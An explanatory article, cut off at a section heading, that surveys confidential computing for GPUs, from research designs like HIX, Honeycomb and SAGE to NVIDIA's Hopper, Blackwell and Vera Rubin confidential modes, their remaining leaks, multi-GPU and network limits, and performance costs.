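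In tests with a real GPU and emulated CPU features, HIX slowed a set of standard benchmarks by 26.8% on average. A program that mostly did arithmetic ran as fast as before, while one that sent 256 MB to the GPU and did little with it took 154% longer. HIX encrypts the customer's data on its way to the GPU, but someone with physical access to the machine could inject commands into the PCIe link or read the GPU's memory directly. Jang and colleagues accepted this protection, which was weaker than what SGX itself offered at the time, so that HIX could use an unmodified GPU. Intel would still have had to change its processors before customers could use the design.

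### A driver too large to trust

HIX protects the driver from the operating system but not the customer from bugs in the driver. The same is true of many other designs. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) found that most GPU TEEs rely on a CPU TEE to protect the driver, which makes the driver part of the trusted computing base.

GPU software adds a lot of code. Mai and colleagues put the driver for their AMD card at about two million lines, and the compiler and its tools at about two million more. The parts of the driver that the card needs come to about 608,000 lines, and the libraries that applications use add another 397,000. Much of this software is also hard for outsiders to inspect. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver, but Gu and colleagues report that most of the components related to confidential computing remain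 closed, including the firmware.

Drivers have also accumulated many paths for moving data over the years. Gu and colleagues describe separate paths in NVIDIA's system, including those for ordinary memory transfers, commands and error reports. The paths use different formats and transfer sizes. To keep existing applications working, designers have to protect every path, and a single mistake can expose data.

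Mai and colleagues tried to remove both the driver and the compiler from the trusted computing base. Their system, Honeycomb, inspects each GPU program's machine code before the program runs to determine which memory it can access. Suppose threads 0 to 999 each write a 4-byte number, with thread *i* writing to address *base* + 4*i*. The writes cover 4,000 bytes starting at *base*, so Honeycomb only has to confirm that this range lies within the program's own memory. If the program instead reads *i* from a table in memory, Honeycomb cannot determine the address in advance, so the developer has to add a check that runs every time the code runs.

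Two small monitoring programs enforce the results. One runs inside the customer's virtual machine and blocks any GPU program that has not passed inspection. The other runs beneath the driver and stops the driver from giving the same private page to two applications. The trusted computing base shrinks to about 83,000 lines of code, compared with 1.5 million for the parts of Linux and its GPU driver that Mai and colleagues counted.

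Honeycomb works particularly well for neural networks because matrix multiplication accesses memory in regular patterns. Running the language model BERT took 2% longer, and training a small GPT model showed no slowdown. An image-processing program slowed down the most, by 27%, largely because a replacement driver copied large images slowly. Inspecting all 73 GPU programs in the GPT test took 162 milliseconds, and this happens only once, when the application loads.

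To get the low overhead, developers must specify facts that the inspection relies on, such as that a matrix lies entirely within a program's private memory. The GPT test needed 1,529 of these statements, though a script can write many of them. Honeycomb also needs a secure connection to the GPU's registers, which it cannot provide by itself. Mai and colleagues had not yet managed to run the driver's virtual machine under SEV-SNP, so their prototype did not implement the full design.

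If a server has several kinds of accelerator and one trusted operating system contains all their drivers, a flaw in any driver endangers everyone's data. *CRONUS*, by Jiang, Qi and colleagues, uses Arm's TrustZone to give each accelerator its own small operating system, isolated from the others. A customer who uses only the GPU then need not trust the drivers for anything else. If one accelerator fails, its operating system can restart in hundreds of milliseconds, whereas rebooting the whole machine would take minutes.

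CRONUS added less than 7.1% to computation time in tests with an NVIDIA GPU and a neural processing unit, and it works with existing drivers and accelerators. Jiang and colleagues set three requirements for such a system, which are to support unmodified accelerators, let several users share an accelerator, and isolate accelerators from one another. They argue that changing accelerators or buses requires cooperation between many hardware companies and that the resulting hardware is slow to verify. But using unmodified hardware limits what CRONUS can protect. Wang and colleagues list it among the designs that leave data open to physical attack in the server's memory, in the GPU's memory and on the PCIe link.

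### Why outsiders could not change the GPU

Gu and colleagues say one of the greatest challenges in this research is that outsiders cannot alter commercial GPUs. The circuits are fixed at manufacture, and the firmware is closed. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, a security processor also verifies NVIDIA's digital signature on key firmware before letting it run, so a researcher who wrote firmware with Graviton's checks could not load it. The signature check can't simply be removed, because a TEE needs it to stop the owner from loading malicious firmware. Researchers have generally had more freedom to alter less common accelerators.

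Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023), in *SAGE*, tried to secure a GPU without its maker's help by timing a computation on it. An SGX enclave on the CPU sends the GPU a set of random numbers and starts timing. The GPU then runs a function that computes a checksum of its own code, beginning from those numbers. The function keeps all the GPU's processing units busy, so any instructions an attacker adds should make it finish late. A correct checksum that arrives on time is evidence that nobody has altered the function. The function then establishes a secret key with the enclave and starts the customer's program.

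The timing has to be precise. On an NVIDIA A100, the function took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the researchers set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. Adding a single do-nothing instruction to the function's main loop raised the average to 0.4977 seconds, and even the fastest run, at 0.4966 seconds, was over the limit. The researchers expect about one run in 200 of the unmodified function to miss the limit and need repeating. The CPU also has to compute the correct checksum itself, which took 102 seconds on the server with SGX.

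With this fast version, an attacker could run altered code while computing the checksum from a clean copy elsewhere in memory. To stop this, Ivanov and colleagues made the function rewrite some of its own instructions as it ran. But the GPU then had to keep fetching new instructions and reached only 75% of its peak speed, leaving spare capacity that an attacker might use. A third version rewrote itself and kept the GPU fully busy, but the CPU needed 39 minutes to check it, which the researchers considered impractical.

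Once set up, SAGE added less than 5% to the running time of GPU programs that originally took more than 14 milliseconds, not counting encryption. The enclave needs the GPU's exact model and clock speed, because a faster GPU could run extra instructions undetected. Ivanov and colleagues therefore assume that whoever manages the hardware is honest, and defend only against remote attackers who control the software. This assumption is a larger weakness than the slowdown. SAGE may help a company that owns its GPUs, but a customer renting a server needs protection from the server's owner.

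Unlike outsiders, a GPU maker can burn a secret key into the chip, put access checks in the units that control memory, and sign the firmware that operates them. NVIDIA was the first to sell a GPU with such protection, in its Hopper generation. Still, Sridhara and colleagues note that connecting NVIDIA's GPUs to AMD's confidential virtual machines required NVIDIA to work with AMD and Microsoft's Azure.

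## How does NVIDIA's confidential mode protect a single GPU?

NVIDIA introduced its confidential mode on the H100, the first Hopper GPU, with early access in July 2023 and general release in February 2024 (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The mode needs a CPU with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The server's operator assigns the whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine, and NVIDIA's driver runs inside that virtual machine, where the hypervisor cannot access it. This creates two protected areas, one in the CPU's memory and one in the GPU's, joined by a PCIe link that an attacker may control.

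*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's threat model, in which the attacker can do almost anything except open the GPU's package. The attacker can run the host, change the GPU's settings, install different firmware, move the GPU from one virtual machine to another and record PCIe traffic. Because the threat model excludes opening the package, the H100 leaves its high-bandwidth memory unencrypted and protects it with access control alone. Calculations on data already in the GPU therefore run at their normal speed.

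NVIDIA publishes overviews of the mode but no full specification. Much of the detail comes from a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They presented a later version at the MLSys conference in 2026. They used a server with two AMD EPYC 9634 processors and eight H100 GPUs, one of which they assigned to a confidential virtual machine. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver (versions 550 and 570) and compared the results with the company's patents. To observe the closed parts, they replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library that NVIDIA's software calls, with a modified copy.

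### Starting the GPU

The operator switches the mode on from the host or through the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance. The customer doesn't have to trust the operator to do this, because the GPU's signed attestation report includes its security settings. A customer who checks the report can refuse to use a GPU that has the mode off.

The confidential-mode setting takes effect when the GPU resets. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that the reset locks the GPU's memory until firmware has wiped it, so nobody can read what the previous customer left behind. The firmware also clears the registers and on-chip memory. According to NVIDIA's walkthrough, it then sets up a firewall before enabling the PCIe link.

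Three small control processors start one after another, and each checks the code of the next. The first is the Foundation Security Processor, whose permanent boot code checks its firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip made by Microchip also checks that firmware. The second is the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources and responds to the driver. The third is the Secure Processor, which NVIDIA calls SEC2. It verifies signed commands and wipes memory.

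The system processor's code ships with the driver, so NVIDIA can update it without rewriting the GPU's permanent storage. When the driver loads, it sends the foundation processor the location of a short starting program, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The foundation processor runs the program only if the signature is valid. The program then fetches and checks the system processor's main firmware. An attacker on the host can alter the starting program or the firmware, but the altered code will fail its check.

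A valid signature shows that NVIDIA released the firmware, but old versions with known flaws also have valid signatures, so the customer has to rely on attestation to detect them.

How SEC2 starts is less clear, because it happens entirely inside the GPU. Gu and colleagues assume that the system processor verifies a signature on SEC2's firmware but could not confirm it. NVIDIA's documents also differ on which processor produces attestation reports. Its patents assign the job to SEC2, while a 2023 company presentation assigns it to the foundation processor. The difference does not affect security, since the customer must trust both processors. In *About CE and SEC2*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a reply to a question about how SEC2 and the copy engines work described them as internal names for hardware that the company does not document further.

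### Closing the GPU to the host

A CPU normally accesses a GPU through windows in the CPU's address space, one for the GPU's control registers and another for its memory. The host can still use both windows after it assigns the GPU to a virtual machine, so the firewall has to restrict them.

In GPU memory, the firewall blocks outside access to a protected region that can take up most of the space. Gu and colleagues give the example of 90%, or 72 GB of an H100's 80 GB. Once one of the GPU's compute engines has used the protected region, the hardware stops it from accessing any memory outside that region. A customer's program can send data out only through the copy engines, which encrypt it on the way, so even a faulty program cannot write plaintext weights to memory that the host can read. NVIDIA's GPUs already had a similar region for films, which kept decoded frames in GPU memory until they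 went to the display.

In confidential mode, the H100 also lets the management controller read only basic information about the card's health, and none of the customer's data. It disables the debugging port, and it turns off the performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. A separate developer mode turns the counters back on, so customers should check that a production GPU is not running in it.

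Gu and colleagues tested how well the firewall hides the control registers. They used two H100s, one in ordinary mode and one in confidential mode. On each GPU, they read the whole 16 MB register window from the host four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads.

| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
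| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

In confidential mode, a firewall hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host. When Gu and colleagues scanned the registers, the number of addresses that returned a value fell from about 333,000 in ordinary mode to 1,042, a drop of more than 99%. Their conference slides say the firewall hides 99.78% of the registers, but that overstates its effect because most of the hidden addresses gave nothing useful in ordinary mode either. NVIDIA has not documented the 1,042 addresses that are still readable, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are harmless. The researchers asked the company to explain what they do and why the host needs them. The scan also tested only reading, and an attacker might be able to write to some registers.

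### Agreeing on keys

With the firewall in place, the driver must exchange secrets with the GPU over a link that the host can read. It uses SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for identifying devices and setting up encrypted connections. The driver and the system processor use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to create a shared secret, which stays secret even if an attacker records every message.

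A toy version uses two public numbers, 23 and 5. The driver picks a private number, 3, divides 5³ by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The GPU picks 7, divides 5⁷ by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The driver then divides 17³ by 23, the GPU divides 10⁷ by 23, and both get a remainder of 14. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 10 and 17 but neither private number. Anyone could find private numbers this small by trial and error, but nobody knows a practical way to find them at the sizes real systems use.

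An attacker on the host could still run one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, and pass messages between them. The virtual machine therefore also has to check the GPU's certificate and attestation report.

The driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the shared secret:

| Hardware | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| System processor | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) | 6 |
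| SEC2 | Encryption and signing for applications (2), for the driver (2) and for memory wiping (2) | 6 |
| Copy engines | Eight engines, each with keys for applications and for the driver, in both directions (8 × 2 × 2) | 32 |

Because the keys are separate, a key stolen from one application's connection would not decrypt the driver's traffic, and an attacker cannot pass off a message from one route as one from another. All six of SEC2's keys protect messages sent to it. SEC2 can decrypt and verify but cannot encrypt, so it has no key for its replies.

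The keys last until the GPU resets. Drivers often shut down when no program is using the GPU. In confidential mode, this would destroy the keys, and the GPU would have to reset again and wipe its memory before starting a new session. Nertney therefore tells developers to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded.

### How a weight reaches the GPU

Suppose a company loads a model into its confidential virtual machine, and one of the weights is 0.75. The weight stays encrypted in the server's main memory and is decrypted only inside the CPU.

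CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, then encrypts a block of weights with one of the copy-engine keys. It puts the ciphertext and an authentication code, or tag, in the staging buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches both over PCIe, checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes it to the protected region. The GPU's arithmetic units can now read 0.75. The hypervisor, or someone with a probe on the PCIe link, sees only ciphertext. The CPU tends to be the slower side because it encrypts in software, while the GPU decrypts in hardware. In NVIDIA's early measurements, the limit was roughly 4 GB per second.

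Gu and colleagues could trace only part of this route because the parts of CUDA that handle it are closed-source. They saw CUDA request the copy-engine keys from the kernel driver and call OpenSSL to encrypt and decrypt. NVIDIA's white papers describe the rest.

The encryption method is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. In simplified form:

ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ stream(key, counter)

tag = T(key, counter, ciphertext)

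Here ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, the stream is a sequence of random-looking bits, and T is the function that computes the tag. The counter, called an initialization vector, has to change with every message because reusing it with the same key would repeat the stream. If the driver encrypted 1011 and 0010 with the same stream, 0110, the ciphertexts would be 1101 and 0100. An attacker who combined the ciphertexts with ⊕ would get 1001, the same result as combining the plaintexts, and would know which bits of the plaintexts differ. The counter has 96 bits, and NVIDIA's software replaces the key before the values run out.

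The counter also prevents replay attacks. Suppose a company replaces faulty model weights with corrected ones. An attacker who saved the old ciphertext from the staging buffer might try to put it back so that the GPU loads the faulty weights again. If the old block used counter 41, the virtual machine and the copy engine both moved on to 42 after that transfer. The copy engine uses its own counter and ignores any value in the message, so it computes a tag for the old block with 42 or a later number. The result doesn't match the block's original tag, and the transfer fails.

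Blocks that arrive out of order fail the same way. The host can therefore interrupt the transfer, but NVIDIA, like the CPU makers, does not try to guarantee availability. The PCIe link is better protected against replays than the server's main memory is under SEV-SNP or TDX.

Results return by the reverse route. A copy engine encrypts them with a different key, and software in the virtual machine checks and decrypts them.

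### What the host can still see

Weights are only part of the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. Gu and colleagues identified six routes between the two and looked for anything that remained exposed in memory the host can read.

| Route | What the host can see | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's commands to the system processor | Message headers, queue positions and memory addresses | Confirmed leak, tampering possible |
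| Driver's memory transfers through the system processor | How long each transfer takes | Potential leak, low risk |
| Reports of memory faults | A pointer that moves with each new report | Potential leak, low risk |
| Commands for unified memory | SEC2's command queue and completion signals | Confirmed leak, tampering possible |
| Commands for wiping memory | The commands and their completion signals | Confirmed leak, tampering possible |
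| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The best-documented leak is on the command route, which the driver uses to send instructions, such as a request to copy memory, to the system processor. The content of each command is encrypted, but its header is not, and the header gives the number of queue elements the command takes up. The researchers matched their logs against 1,588 types of command. They say that when a command takes up more than one element, the number identifies its type with high accuracy.

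An attacker would first have to find the headers in the server's large memory. NVIDIA's layout makes this easy because a table in unprotected memory lists the addresses of all the queue pages, starting with its own. An attacker can check each 4 KB page until one begins with its own address, then use the table's 129 entries to find the rest of the queues. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the exposure by printing these structures from the hypervisor.

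The hypervisor can also change the pointers that mark the next command to read. The researchers warn that this might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, but they do not report a working attack. NVIDIA's counters should cause repeated or reordered commands to fail their checks, in which case the attacker could disrupt the work but not redirect it.

Unified memory is a CUDA feature that moves data between the CPU and the GPU automatically. SEC2 helps set up unified memory's command channels, and part of SEC2's own queue is neither encrypted nor signed. An attacker could point the queue to malicious commands, but SEC2 would reject them because they lack a valid signature. In 2025 the researchers classed this weakness as denial of service, which the threat model excludes. In the 2026 version they call it a breach of confidentiality and a partial loss of integrity. The technical finding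 is the same in both papers, so the change reflects a stricter judgement.

The wiping commands are also signed, so an attacker cannot change which memory the GPU erases. But they are not encrypted, and because SEC2 cannot encrypt its replies, an attacker could forge the signal that a wipe has finished. Gu and colleagues do not show that anyone could recover data this way.

The evidence for the low-risk leaks is weaker. The researchers timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the system processor. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer could tell large from small. These transfers mostly carry the driver's housekeeping data, since weights travel through the copy engines. The pointer for memory faults shows when a fault occurs, but faults are rare.

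None of the confirmed leaks exposed a weight, a prompt or a key, but they could help an attacker work out what kind of job is running and when. The host can already learn some of this by watching encrypted data pass through the staging buffer, so the practical harm is probably small. The bigger gap in the evidence concerns CUDA, which carries the weights and prompts. NVIDIA says it encrypts and signs command buffers and GPU programs before they cross the link. Gu and colleagues found nothing to contradict this but could not verify it.

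The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. They recommend encrypting the headers and queues too, and either making transfers take constant time or adding random delays. Their paper does not mention a reply from the company.

### The price of compatibility

NVIDIA wanted existing CUDA programs to run in confidential mode without changes, and most do. One CUDA function, however, returns an error because it would give the GPU direct access to the virtual machine's private memory. Programs that use pinned memory, which is CPU memory the GPU can normally read directly, still work but run more slowly because the driver has to encrypt the data and move it through the staging buffer.

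NVIDIA changed much of the underlying system so that existing programs could run unmodified. Ordinary GPU software relies on memory that both the CPU and the GPU can read and write. In confidential mode, the host can also access any memory they share, so NVIDIA had to find a replacement for each use of it.

Unified memory shows how much work confidential mode involves. To change an entry in the GPU's page tables in ordinary mode, the driver writes commands to shared memory, adds their location to a queue and notifies a copy engine. The engine runs the commands and updates a number the driver watches. In confidential mode, the queue must be inside the GPU's protected region, where the driver cannot write to it.

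NVIDIA's solution starts with signed instructions to SEC2, which sets up 16 pairs of channels inside the protected region. One channel in each pair launches work, and its partner prepares it for the next job. When the driver wants to change a page-table entry, it encrypts the commands and a second set of instructions for launching them, then puts both in the staging buffer. The launch channel decrypts and runs the second set, which decrypts the commands and starts them on another copy engine. The partner channel then moves the launch channel's queue forward two steps, which returns it to the point where it can decrypt again. Finally, the GPU sends encrypted completion signals for the driver to check.

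The exposed headers and queues come from older software that, according to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA has to update one piece at a time. This work is ongoing. Earlier drivers used the same signing key for unified memory and memory wiping, while newer ones have two keys just for wiping. One is an encryption key that the driver does not yet use, and the researchers suspect NVIDIA plans to encrypt the wiping commands with it.

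This complexity raises design costs, because engineers have to convert and test every route. It also raises upkeep costs, because a new driver can change how a route works, and anyone who wants to be sure of the protection has to examine that route again. Customers also get weaker assurance, since even a team of specialists with access to the hardware could not determine how the most important route works. Nobody outside NVIDIA can put a figure on the engineering cost, because the company does not publish it.

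NVIDIA could have used a simpler design if it had required customers to rewrite their programs. Intel required that with SGX, and few cloud users adopted it. NVIDIA's choice to support existing programs was probably sensible commercially, and AMD and Intel made a similar choice with confidential virtual machines. But a confidential virtual machine can do most of its work in memory that the CPU already protects, whereas almost everything a GPU does begins with a message from another chip.

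Many of the extra mechanisms exist because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. Newer hardware can in principle remove that restriction by encrypting the PCIe link, but in its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) still listed the single-GPU mode on Hopper as using a staging buffer.

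## How is protection extended across many GPUs?

Many current models are too large for the single-GPU mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested one with 397 billion one-byte weights, or 397 GB. The weights alone would nearly fill five H100s with 80 GB of memory each, and users' requests take up memory too. The B200, from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, has about 183 GB of usable memory, so the weights would still need three GPUs.

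GPUs that share a model have to exchange data constantly. Suppose one step in a layer is 2×1 + 1×5 + 3×2 + 4×1 = 17, where the first number in each product is a weight. If one GPU holds the first two weights and another holds the last two, the first gets 7 and the second gets 10. Neither can continue until they have exchanged and added their results, an operation called an all-reduce. Splitting a model this way is called tensor parallelism, and it requires all-reduces in every layer for every token.

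GPUs in the same server exchange these results over NVLink, which is much faster than PCIe. In the eight-GPU H100 server that Gu and colleagues used, every GPU connects to four NVSwitch chips, which route the traffic. The results are computed from users' prompts, so they need protection too.

The single-GPU mode cannot extend protection across multiple GPUs. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, it allows only one GPU per confidential virtual machine and no direct communication between GPUs. That release lets one server host several confidential virtual machines with a GPU each, which helps a provider serve more customers but not run a larger model.

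### Eight Hopper GPUs with an open link

NVIDIA's first multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns eight Hopper GPUs and all four switches to one confidential virtual machine. Data moving between the CPU and the GPUs is still encrypted and passes through staging buffers, but data moving over NVLink is unencrypted.

Hopper's copy engines can encrypt data, and Gu and colleagues outline how GPUs could encrypt the data they send each other. The sending GPU would encrypt the data and put it in the small part of its memory outside the protected region. The receiving GPU would copy the ciphertext and decrypt it into its own protected region. Each pair of GPUs would need its own keys, so eight GPUs would need keys for 28 pairs. NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption from this mode to improve performance, according to its general release announcement.

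One customer gets all the GPUs and switches, so no other customer's software shares the links. Someone with physical access could still tap them, as a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum confirms in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*. The reply argues that equipment to record and decode NVLink traffic may be hard to obtain because NVLink is proprietary. That defence is weak against a government or a well-funded competitor, and it falls short of a goal in Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, that devices inserted into buses such as PCIe should not be able to leak data. Prompts are probably more exposed than weights, because each GPU normally loads its share of the weights over encrypted PCIe and NVLink mostly carries intermediate results.

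Protected PCIe works only on air-cooled servers with exactly this layout, so a customer whose model needs five GPUs has to take all eight. It also cannot replace its encryption keys while the virtual machine is running. If the counters for a key run out, transfers fail and the application crashes. The customer must shut down the virtual machine and start it again to get new keys.

### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

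Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts and decrypts NVLink traffic. According to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, it runs at or near the speed of the link, but Asad and Grunseid measured a bandwidth loss of roughly 10% to 18%. Up to eight GPUs can belong to one confidential virtual machine.

Software support came later than the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper described the eight-GPU mode in August 2025, but NVIDIA's release notes that month still limited Blackwell to one GPU per virtual machine. In the forum thread, a user who gave eight GPUs to a confidential virtual machine found that NVLink did not appear. A later post reports that eight-GPU B200 systems work with driver 590. By July 2026, NVIDIA listed its HGX B200 and HGX B300 servers as supporting encrypted NVLink across up to eight GPUs.

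Asad and Grunseid used the mode on eight B200s, but they assumed it was secure and measured only its speed. The slowdown they found is consistent with working encryption but doesn't show that the encryption is sound.

NVIDIA also had to add encryption for a cheaper Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition. Its memory chips sit outside the GPU's package, so the card encrypts data on its way to and from them. The August 2025 release supported this card only in single-GPU mode.

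### A protected rack

NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area from a server to a rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain covering 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the links between them. VentureBeat, reporting on NVIDIA's announcement of the system at the CES trade show in 2026, called it the first to provide rack-scale confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink.

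| System | Processors in one protected area | CPU–GPU link | GPU–GPU link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 GPU | Encrypted | Not available |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell, multi-GPU mode | Up to 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted |

NVIDIA makes both the CPU and the GPU in the Vera Rubin rack, so it no longer depends on AMD or Intel to connect the two protected areas. That should make the design easier to coordinate, but customers must trust one company for nearly everything. On its product page, NVIDIA promises speeds close to those of an unprotected rack but doesn't explain how the processors establish shared keys. There is therefore much less public evidence for the rack's protection than for that of a single H100.

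A customer that rents whole machines may not need a hypervisor to divide them up. NVIDIA now offers "confidential bare metal", in which the customer runs its own software directly on the host. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the infrastructure owner is outside the trust boundary, while the customer's host software and administrators are trusted. This could suit an AI developer that wants to keep its weights from a data-centre operator, but it would not protect users' prompts from the developer's administrators.

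### Letting a GPU into private memory

The staging buffer between the CPU and the GPU remains even when NVLink is encrypted. Removing the buffer requires the CPU to let the GPU read and write a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly. Two standards make this possible for PCIe devices. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware at both ends of the link and detects tampering. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a virtual machine admits and releases a device.

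Gu and colleagues describe how a confidential virtual machine admits a GPU. When the host assigns the GPU, a trusted security manager on the CPU side contacts a matching manager inside the GPU. The two communicate using SPDM, the standard that NVIDIA's driver already uses to agree on keys. The GPU proves its identity and reports its firmware measurements. The CPU's manager checks this evidence against its security policy and passes it to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision on whether to accept the GPU. TDISP also locks the GPU's configuration during admission so that the host cannot change it after inspection.

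Suppose the virtual machine has accepted the GPU, and the GPU needs to read a weight from private physical page 52. The GPU sends a request with a marker called the T-bit, which identifies it as trusted, and IDE encrypts the request on the link. On the CPU side, the IOMMU, a unit that checks devices' memory accesses, confirms that this GPU may use the virtual machine's memory. The memory controller then decrypts the weight with the virtual machine's key, and IDE encrypts it again for the trip to the GPU. Software on the CPU no longer has to encrypt the weight or copy it to a staging buffer.

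Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO are CPU technologies that prevent the hypervisor from giving a device access to private memory on its own authority. In TDX Connect, the trusted TDX module manages the tables that translate a device's requests into private memory addresses, and the IOMMU enforces them. In SEV-TIO, the IOMMU keeps a Secure Device Table that records each device's security attributes and uses it to control access. ACAI solves the same problem for Arm.

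Direct access could also close some of the leaks Gu and colleagues found in NVIDIA's confidential mode, because the driver could keep the exposed headers and queues in private memory.

But direct access makes the virtual machine's security depend more on the GPU. With staging buffers, a malicious GPU can reach only the pages that the virtual machine shares. TDX Connect adds the GPU to the virtual machine's trusted computing base, so a flaw in the GPU's firmware could expose private data that the virtual machine never sent to it.

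Direct access needs support from several suppliers at once:

| Part | What it needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | TDX Connect or SEV-TIO | Intel and AMD published designs in 2023 |
| PCIe switch, if the server has one | Must pass IDE traffic through | Depends on the server |
| GPU | TDISP and IDE | NVIDIA names Blackwell, not Hopper |
| NVIDIA driver | Direct access to private memory | Version 590 supports only staging buffers |
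| Linux | Link encryption and device checks | First support in version 6.19 (February 2026), with more planned |

In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid reported that the support had still not shipped for their newer combination of an Intel Xeon 6767P, B200 GPUs, NVIDIA driver 595 and Linux 7.0. So as of mid-2026, neither NVIDIA's release notes nor these outside tests showed a combination that let customers use direct access with an NVIDIA GPU. A customer who buys a Blackwell GPU for this feature also depends on the CPU maker, the server maker and the Linux developers to finish their parts.

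### Functions lost under protection

Multicast is one of the more useful functions that confidential mode removes. With multicast, a GPU sends data to an NVSwitch once, and the switch copies it to several other GPUs. To share 1 MB with the other seven GPUs in a server, the GPU sends 1 MB instead of 7 MB. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list six multicast functions that do not work in Protected PCIe mode, and Asad and Grunseid found that multicast was also blocked on Blackwell.

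Protected PCIe also blocks multicast even though it does not encrypt NVLink, so encryption cannot be the whole reason multicast is unavailable. Encryption would still be an obstacle, because a switch cannot simply copy one encrypted message to seven GPUs that each use a different key. Software can exchange the data without multicast, but Asad and Grunseid had to adapt a combined operation that performs an all-reduce and then rescales the result, since it normally relies on the switch.

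Protected PCIe also prevents separate processes from sharing GPU memory through CUDA's usual mechanism, and it supports only one communication library, NVIDIA's NCCL. These restrictions may not be permanent. On Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid successfully ran a custom all-reduce that depends on sharing memory between processes.

It is less clear whether developers will get back CUDA's standard function for timing GPU work. NVIDIA says in its release notes that a future version might enable it. Asad and Grunseid describe it as disabled by design, because precise timings could reveal secrets. They sometimes got negative times from it. Serving software uses such timings to choose the fastest version of an operation, so Asad and Grunseid switched to a different clock on the GPU.

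### Traffic between servers

Some workloads need more GPUs than one server or rack contains, so data has to travel over a network. GPUs normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. NVIDIA lists this feature as incompatible with confidential mode, in which the network card is untrusted.

Data sent between GPUs on different servers has to take a longer route through both servers' CPUs. The sending GPU encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer. The virtual machine on the sending server decrypts it, encrypts it again for the network and gives it to the network card through unprotected memory. The virtual machine on the receiving server decrypts the data and encrypts it for the receiving GPU, which then decrypts it. Each transfer therefore takes three rounds of encryption. The virtual machines also need to check each other's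 attestation before they exchange keys.

This is a problem for services that process prompts on one server and generate the answers on another. The first server has to send its KV cache, the intermediate results the model keeps for each conversation, to the second. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on the encrypted path between a CPU and a GPU. At that speed, a 5 GB cache would take half a second to leave the first GPU and another half second to enter the second, plus network time. Sending the cache in pieces would let these stages overlap. Asad and Grunseid did not test such a service, so its actual slowdown is unknown.

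TDISP could shorten the route if both the GPU and the network card supported it. The virtual machine could then admit both devices and let them exchange data directly. But IDE protects only the PCIe links inside each server, so the network card would have to encrypt the data again before sending it out. The card and its firmware would then become part of the trusted computing base.

A protected rack reduces the need to protect network traffic, because a model that fits on the rack's 72 GPUs can run without sending intermediate results over the network. When a training run uses several racks, the traffic between racks would still need protection.

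### Thirteen components to check

In Protected PCIe mode, a customer has to check 13 components: the CPU's TEE, eight GPUs and four switches. For a confidential virtual machine without a GPU, the customer checks only the CPU's TEE. NVIDIA's attestation here covers the switches as well as the GPUs, which is necessary because the switches handle unencrypted data. Each GPU counts as one component but has three control processors involved in its protection, so the customer relies on the firmware of 24 control processors across the server.

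The customer may have fewer components to check on Blackwell. If the GPUs encrypt traffic end to end, only ciphertext passes through the switches, so the customer could skip them and check nine components. Asad and Grunseid mention attestation reports from the CPU and GPUs but none from the switches, which is consistent with this possibility but doesn't confirm it. In a Vera Rubin rack, the GPUs and CPUs alone total 108 processors.

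Maintenance work need not grow in proportion to the number of GPUs. Eight identical GPUs running the same firmware can share one set of reference values, so a Protected PCIe server needs values for three kinds of component (CPU, GPU and switch) rather than for 13 individual components. But a single GPU with outdated firmware should make the whole server fail attestation, so the operator has to keep all eight up to date.

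## How much speed does protection cost?

A well-tuned model server on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs loses roughly 1% to 3% of its speed in confidential mode, while one running standard software can lose more than a third. Both figures come from Asad and Grunseid's June 2026 study, the most carefully controlled so far. Their employer, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing and benefits from low figures, but they also published the high ones and the raw data behind most of their percentages.

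### The same server with and without protection

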